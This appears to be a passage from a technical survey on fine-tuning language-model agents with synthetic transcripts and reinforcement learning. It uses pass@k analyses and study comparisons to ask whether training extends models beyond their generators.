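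The choice of generator made a large difference in some tasks. Li, Inan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 transcripts from either GPT-5 or o4-mini. The model solved 40.2% of the retail tasks and 30% of the airline tasks when trained on GPT-5's transcripts, compared with 28.7% and 20% when trained on o4-mini's. GPT-5 itself scores only one percentage point higher than o4-mini on the airline tasks, so a generator's own score is a poor guide to how useful its transcripts will be. On office tasks, which require several programs such as a calendar and a spreadsheet, the trained model scored about one point higher with o4-mini's transcripts.

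Simulated transcripts, in which the tool responses are invented, worked about as well for training as the same number of originals in office and web tasks, and better on τ²-Bench. They are also much easier to produce in large numbers. Qwen3-8B solved 35.7% of the τ²-Bench tasks after training on the 5,000 originals and 49.3% after training on the larger simulated set.

The researchers then trained the agent further with online reinforcement learning, in which o4-mini simulated the customer and the tools and judged whether the agent had succeeded. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on τ²-Bench only slightly, from 49.3% to 51.0%. On office tasks with two programs, training with simulated tools raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 57.8% to 64.7%, while training with the real tools raised it only to 60.8%.

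One reason may be that the simulated tools gave better feedback. When the agent tried to schedule a meeting at an impossible time, the real software returned a fixed error message, whereas o4-mini explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. However, the reported percentages suggest that the test had about 51 tasks, which would make the advantage over real tools two tasks. The simulator's prompt also contained the data for each office task, so o4-mini did not have to invent everything. The trained model averaged 49.6% across tasks with two and three programs, far below o4-mini's 78.6%.

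### Giving synthetic transcripts different weights

A developer with a few real transcripts and many synthetic ones also has to decide how much weight to give each kind. If all transcripts count equally, the agent learns mostly from the synthetic ones, in which customers are too agreeable. Discarding the synthetic transcripts may leave too little data to learn from.

BOOST, the method in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), learns a separate weight for every transcript. "Bilevel" means that one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner one trains the agent on the weighted transcripts, and the outer one adjusts the weights based on the result. Across three environments and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, BOOST did better than both weighting all transcripts equally and adding synthetic data in fixed proportions. The advantage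 was greatest where data were scarce.

The learned weights were highest for the synthetic transcripts that most resembled real ones and reduced the influence of noisy data, although nobody had labelled any transcript as good or bad. Weighting addresses part of the gap between simulated and real users, provided that some of the synthetic users behave realistically. It cannot add a type of user that the generator never writes, such as an impatient customer.

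Like filtered cloning, BOOST treats each transcript as a whole. Its developers suggest weighting individual steps instead.

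## Tests by repeated sampling

An agent that scores higher on average than its generator may only be doing more often what the generator already did occasionally. To find out whether training adds anything else, researchers sample the original model and the trained model many times on each task and look for tasks that only the trained model ever solves. The original model counts as the generator here because online reinforcement learning starts from its transcripts. The test needs solutions that a program can check, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

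### Counting successes over many attempts

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. An estimate from only $k$ attempts is noisy. Researchers therefore draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts contains a success:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

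Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is $1-56/120\approx0.53$. When $k=n$, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The average over tasks is then the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

Training can raise a model's pass@$k$ at small $k$ and lower it at large $k$. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks 5% of the time, and after training it always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but a developer who wants to continue training it no longer gets any successes on half of the tasks.

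### What a run of failures can prove

If the generator solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, it will fail every attempt in about 94% of tests with 64 samples, since $0.999^{64}\approx0.94$. If training raises the success rate to 5%, the trained model will almost certainly solve the task within 64 attempts. Training then appears to have added a new ability, although it has only made an existing solution fifty times as common.

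Drawing more samples without a success lowers the plausible upper limit on a model's success rate, but can't show that the rate is zero. At the usual 95% confidence level, 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, and 8,192 failures with a rate of up to about one in 2,700. Since a language model gives almost any text some probability, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, ask which tasks a model solves within a stated number of attempts, rather than whether training changes the support (the set of texts with nonzero probability).

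Chance also affects which tasks count as solved. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 47% of tests with 64 samples. Two tests of the same unchanged model will therefore give different results for that task about half the time, and out of ten such tasks, about five will appear to have been gained or lost.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error at large $k$. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly do so in 8,192.

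### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and were tested on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

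In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
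| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the last 300 steps raised the score with one attempt by only 3.2 points, less than half of the total gain. They lowered the score with 256 attempts by 4.4 points, which was most of the total loss.

In two comparisons of which problems were solved, the trained model solved almost none that its starting model had missed. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and another trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

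To see whether the original models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On grade-school mathematics, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, they found one for five of the original model's six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and for four of the trained model's six. In these small samples, the original model did not appear to rely more on luck than the trained model. The same reversal appeared in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

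A trained model's answers vary less, which explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the original's, it solved somewhat more problems at large $k$ but still fewer than the original. Adding a weak KL penalty kept pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, consistent with the proof that such a penalty does not prevent coverage collapse. Drawing 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 during training helped a little.

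Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model's abilities set an upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve, but their trained models fell well short of that bound. They compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 on new problems was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. The immediate obstacle for these models was that training did not make them reliably produce solutions the original model could already find.

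The pattern changed when the solutions came from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its own starting model at every number of attempts. This does not contradict the bound, because DeepSeek-R1, not the starting model, generated the training solutions.

### Gains and losses after longer training

ProRL replied that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if training runs long enough. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL attributes the pattern that Yue and colleagues found to specialised fields in which the original model was already well trained. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for much longer than usual, with reference resets.

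Wu and colleagues tested this reply by tracking results on individual questions. They gave each original model and its trained version between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts at every question in a set of mathematics, science, factual and programming tests.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
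| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Sampling noise would produce roughly equal gains and losses, so it cannot explain 163 losses against 36 gains. Lucky guesses might explain some of the difference. ProRL's final answers to a question varied much less than the original model's, and over thousands of attempts, a model that guesses more varied answers will hit the right one by accident more often. Wu and colleagues warn that rare false acceptances can matter with this many attempts. But version 1 also lost 37 questions and gained 16 in the three programming tests, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

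The counts do support one part of the reply. Of the 48 questions that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics.

On a collection of logic puzzles, the outcome depended heavily on the task. On a hard version of graph colouring, in which neighbouring points must get different colours, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the original model 12%. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the original model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the original model 40%. On three other puzzles, including one with a 20-point graph, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

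They suggest two explanations for these lasting gains. The original model may manage each step of a puzzle but rarely get them all right in one attempt, so training would make complete solutions common enough to observe. Training may also teach the required answer format. Wu and colleagues had to clarify the instructions and convert many of the original model's answers, such as fractions in a different notation, before the checking program would accept them. ProRL, which had trained on this puzzle collection, usually used the right format. Some of the gains its developers reported may therefore have come from better formatting, although the three lasting gains remained after the conversion.

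Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked solutions. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the imitating model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitating model reached 66.9%, the original model 63.2% and the reinforcement-trained model 55.2%. Training on these problems therefore does not necessarily reduce coverage.

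### Discovery first, sharpening later

Most of these models are small. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, without any human-written solutions, and measured pass@1 and pass@1024 during training. Both rose at first, then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the early phase discovery and the later one sharpening, and suggest that the two sides of the dispute were describing different stages of one process.

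The early rise also appears, more weakly, in the smaller experiments. On an easier set of 500 problems, the share that the model in Yue and colleagues' table solved within 256 attempts rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps, then fell to 95.4%. In one of Wu and colleagues' training runs, the number of 2025 AIME problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 21 to 22 of 30 and ended at 20. These are changes of one to nine problems, so they add little support.

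The early rise may have occurred simply because the model learned to write answers long enough to solve some of the problems. Tang and colleagues started from a model that seldom reasoned step by step, and they raised the limit on response length from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000 during the first stage of training.

It is also unclear why pass@1024 levelled off in the large model while similar measures fell in the smaller ones. In the first stage, Tang and colleagues replaced the reference for their KL penalty every 400 steps, the theoretically recommended remedy for coverage collapse. But ProRL also reset its reference, and its model still lost the ability to solve many questions. Model size may matter more, but no experiment has varied model size and reference resets separately.

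Despite the discovery phase, Tang and colleagues regard pre-training as a firm upper limit, arguing that reinforcement learning cannot supply a proof technique that is missing from the pre-training data. They did not test this claim, which would require knowing what a trillion-parameter model's pre-training data contained.

### Questions that need several searches

An agent that uses tools receives new information while it works, unlike a model solving a mathematics problem. Yue and colleagues suggested that this interaction might let reinforcement learning expand what a model can do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with agents that search for information.

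PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when the agent may use its tool at most $T$ times per attempt. It is estimated with the pass@k estimator, separately for each value of $T$. The limit $T$ matters because an agent can find some information only after it has found something else. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent normally has to find out who directed the film before it can look that person up. A thousand attempts with one search each will not help unless the agent already knows or guesses part of the answer.

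Zhai and colleagues used three kinds of test questions, with 100 of each: mathematics problems without a search tool, comparisons that need two independent searches, and questions that need two chained searches, like the one about the director. For each search question, the tool searched ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts.

All the agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned by imitating one transcript for each of 200 search questions. Another trained on the same questions with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each agent then made 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The table shows the percentage of questions solved.

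| Questions | Attempts | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 1 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| | 64 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 1 | 18.6 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| | 64 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two chained searches | 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| | 64 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On chained searches, the pattern is the opposite of the one in mathematics. The reinforcement-trained agent did slightly worse than the original model with one attempt, but better with about four or more. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do.

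The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The reinforcement-trained agent solved five chained questions that the original model did not, and failed on one that the original model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The comparison questions also split five to one in the agent's favor. Combining the two groups gives ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is more persuasive, but Zhai and colleagues did not set out to combine the groups.

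Other results in the study show how easily such counts change. The imitating agent solved five more mathematics problems than the original model, although it had trained only on searches. A version of the reinforcement-trained agent saved 150 steps before training ended solved 78 of the chained questions, so three of the four points of its lead appeared in those last steps.

The reinforcement-trained agent's lead over the original model does not depend on chaining searches. With 64 attempts and only one search per attempt, the trained agent solved 71 of the chained questions and the original model solved 67. With two searches the figures were 80 and 76, and with five they were 81 and 77. The lead was four questions in every case, but it should have grown when a second search became possible if training had mainly taught the agent to build one search on another.

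The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine chained questions that the imitating agent missed, and missed one that the imitating agent solved. Equally good agents would show a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. Compared with the original model, the imitating agent gained three questions and lost seven, which could easily be chance, since equally good agents would show a split at least that uneven 34% of the time.

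Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one result to the learning signal because both agents trained on the same questions, but the agents learned from different transcripts. The reinforcement-trained agent generated about 16,000 transcripts of its own over 1,000 steps, while the imitating agent had 200. Zhai and colleagues built those 200 from a fixed pattern, without running a model, and used annotations that named the two relevant paragraphs, so the "expert" always searched for exactly the right titles. The imitating agent therefore had no examples of a failed search or of recovering from one.

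This may be why the imitating agent's behaviour became so narrow. In 64 attempts at a chained question, it produced about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 45 for the reinforcement-trained agent. The result suggests a risk in imitating a small set of perfect demonstrations, but it does not show what would happen if an agent imitated transcripts written by a language model. A closer test would have trained an agent to imitate the original model's successful attempts.

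On the five questions that only the trained agent solved, its solutions seem close to what the original model already did. In all five, the original model found the right first paragraph but then made a mistake, such as picking the wrong name for the next search. The trained agent started with nearly the same search and copied the right name. Zhai and colleagues infer that training shifted probability towards strategies the original model already had. Their formal definition of an expansion requires a task that the original model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Sixty-four failed attempts cannot prove that these questions meet that definition, and the researchers' own explanation makes it unlikely that they do.

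### A little help from a teacher

Malladi and colleagues' point that a problem gives no learning signal if every attempt fails follows from GRPO's formula. It compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ of its group and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rewards are 0, so is every $\hat A_i$. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use repeated sampling to find such problems and a stronger model to make them learnable. Each round of their method has three steps:

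1. The current model makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, in three separate runs. The number of attempts before the first success determines how difficult the problem is for this model.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 problems, and the current model learns to imitate them. Ten of these problems take the model slightly more than 32 attempts, and the other ten lie just beyond its reach at 256.
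3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but leaves enough that it can sometimes solve.

The next round repeats the measurement, because the policy may now be able to solve problems that it could not solve before. Three rounds use only 60 teacher solutions.

Cai and colleagues tried this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 560 other mathematics problems. Averaged over models and tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the original models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, the models must have lost 38 that they could originally solve. They therefore gained about six problems for every one they lost, whereas Wu and colleagues found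 more losses than gains in every model.

The totals may be unreliable because the figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are inconsistent. The published percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86. Without that model, gains still outnumber losses by 173 to 33.

A more serious doubt is that some of the starting scores are surprisingly low. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems within 256 attempts, while a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 83.3% in Wu and colleagues' tests. Something in the setup, perhaps a low limit on response length or a strict answer format, probably lowered the models' scores. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form, which 60 examples could easily teach.

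Even if the gains are entirely real, adding a teacher changes what the experiment tests, because the trained model now learns from two generators, itself and a stronger one. Its success on new problems shows that a few well-chosen transcripts from the stronger model can help substantially. Amin and colleagues got a similar benefit by giving the original model extra attempts at the problems its successor could not solve. The main experiment by Cai and colleagues does not include that comparison, so it does not show how much of the gain required a teacher.

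### Passing human records

In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so AI systems can go beyond the best human work on record.

To test whether these systems also went beyond their generators, researchers would have to know which models wrote the training transcripts and give those models the same tools and the same number of attempts at each theorem. The leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.
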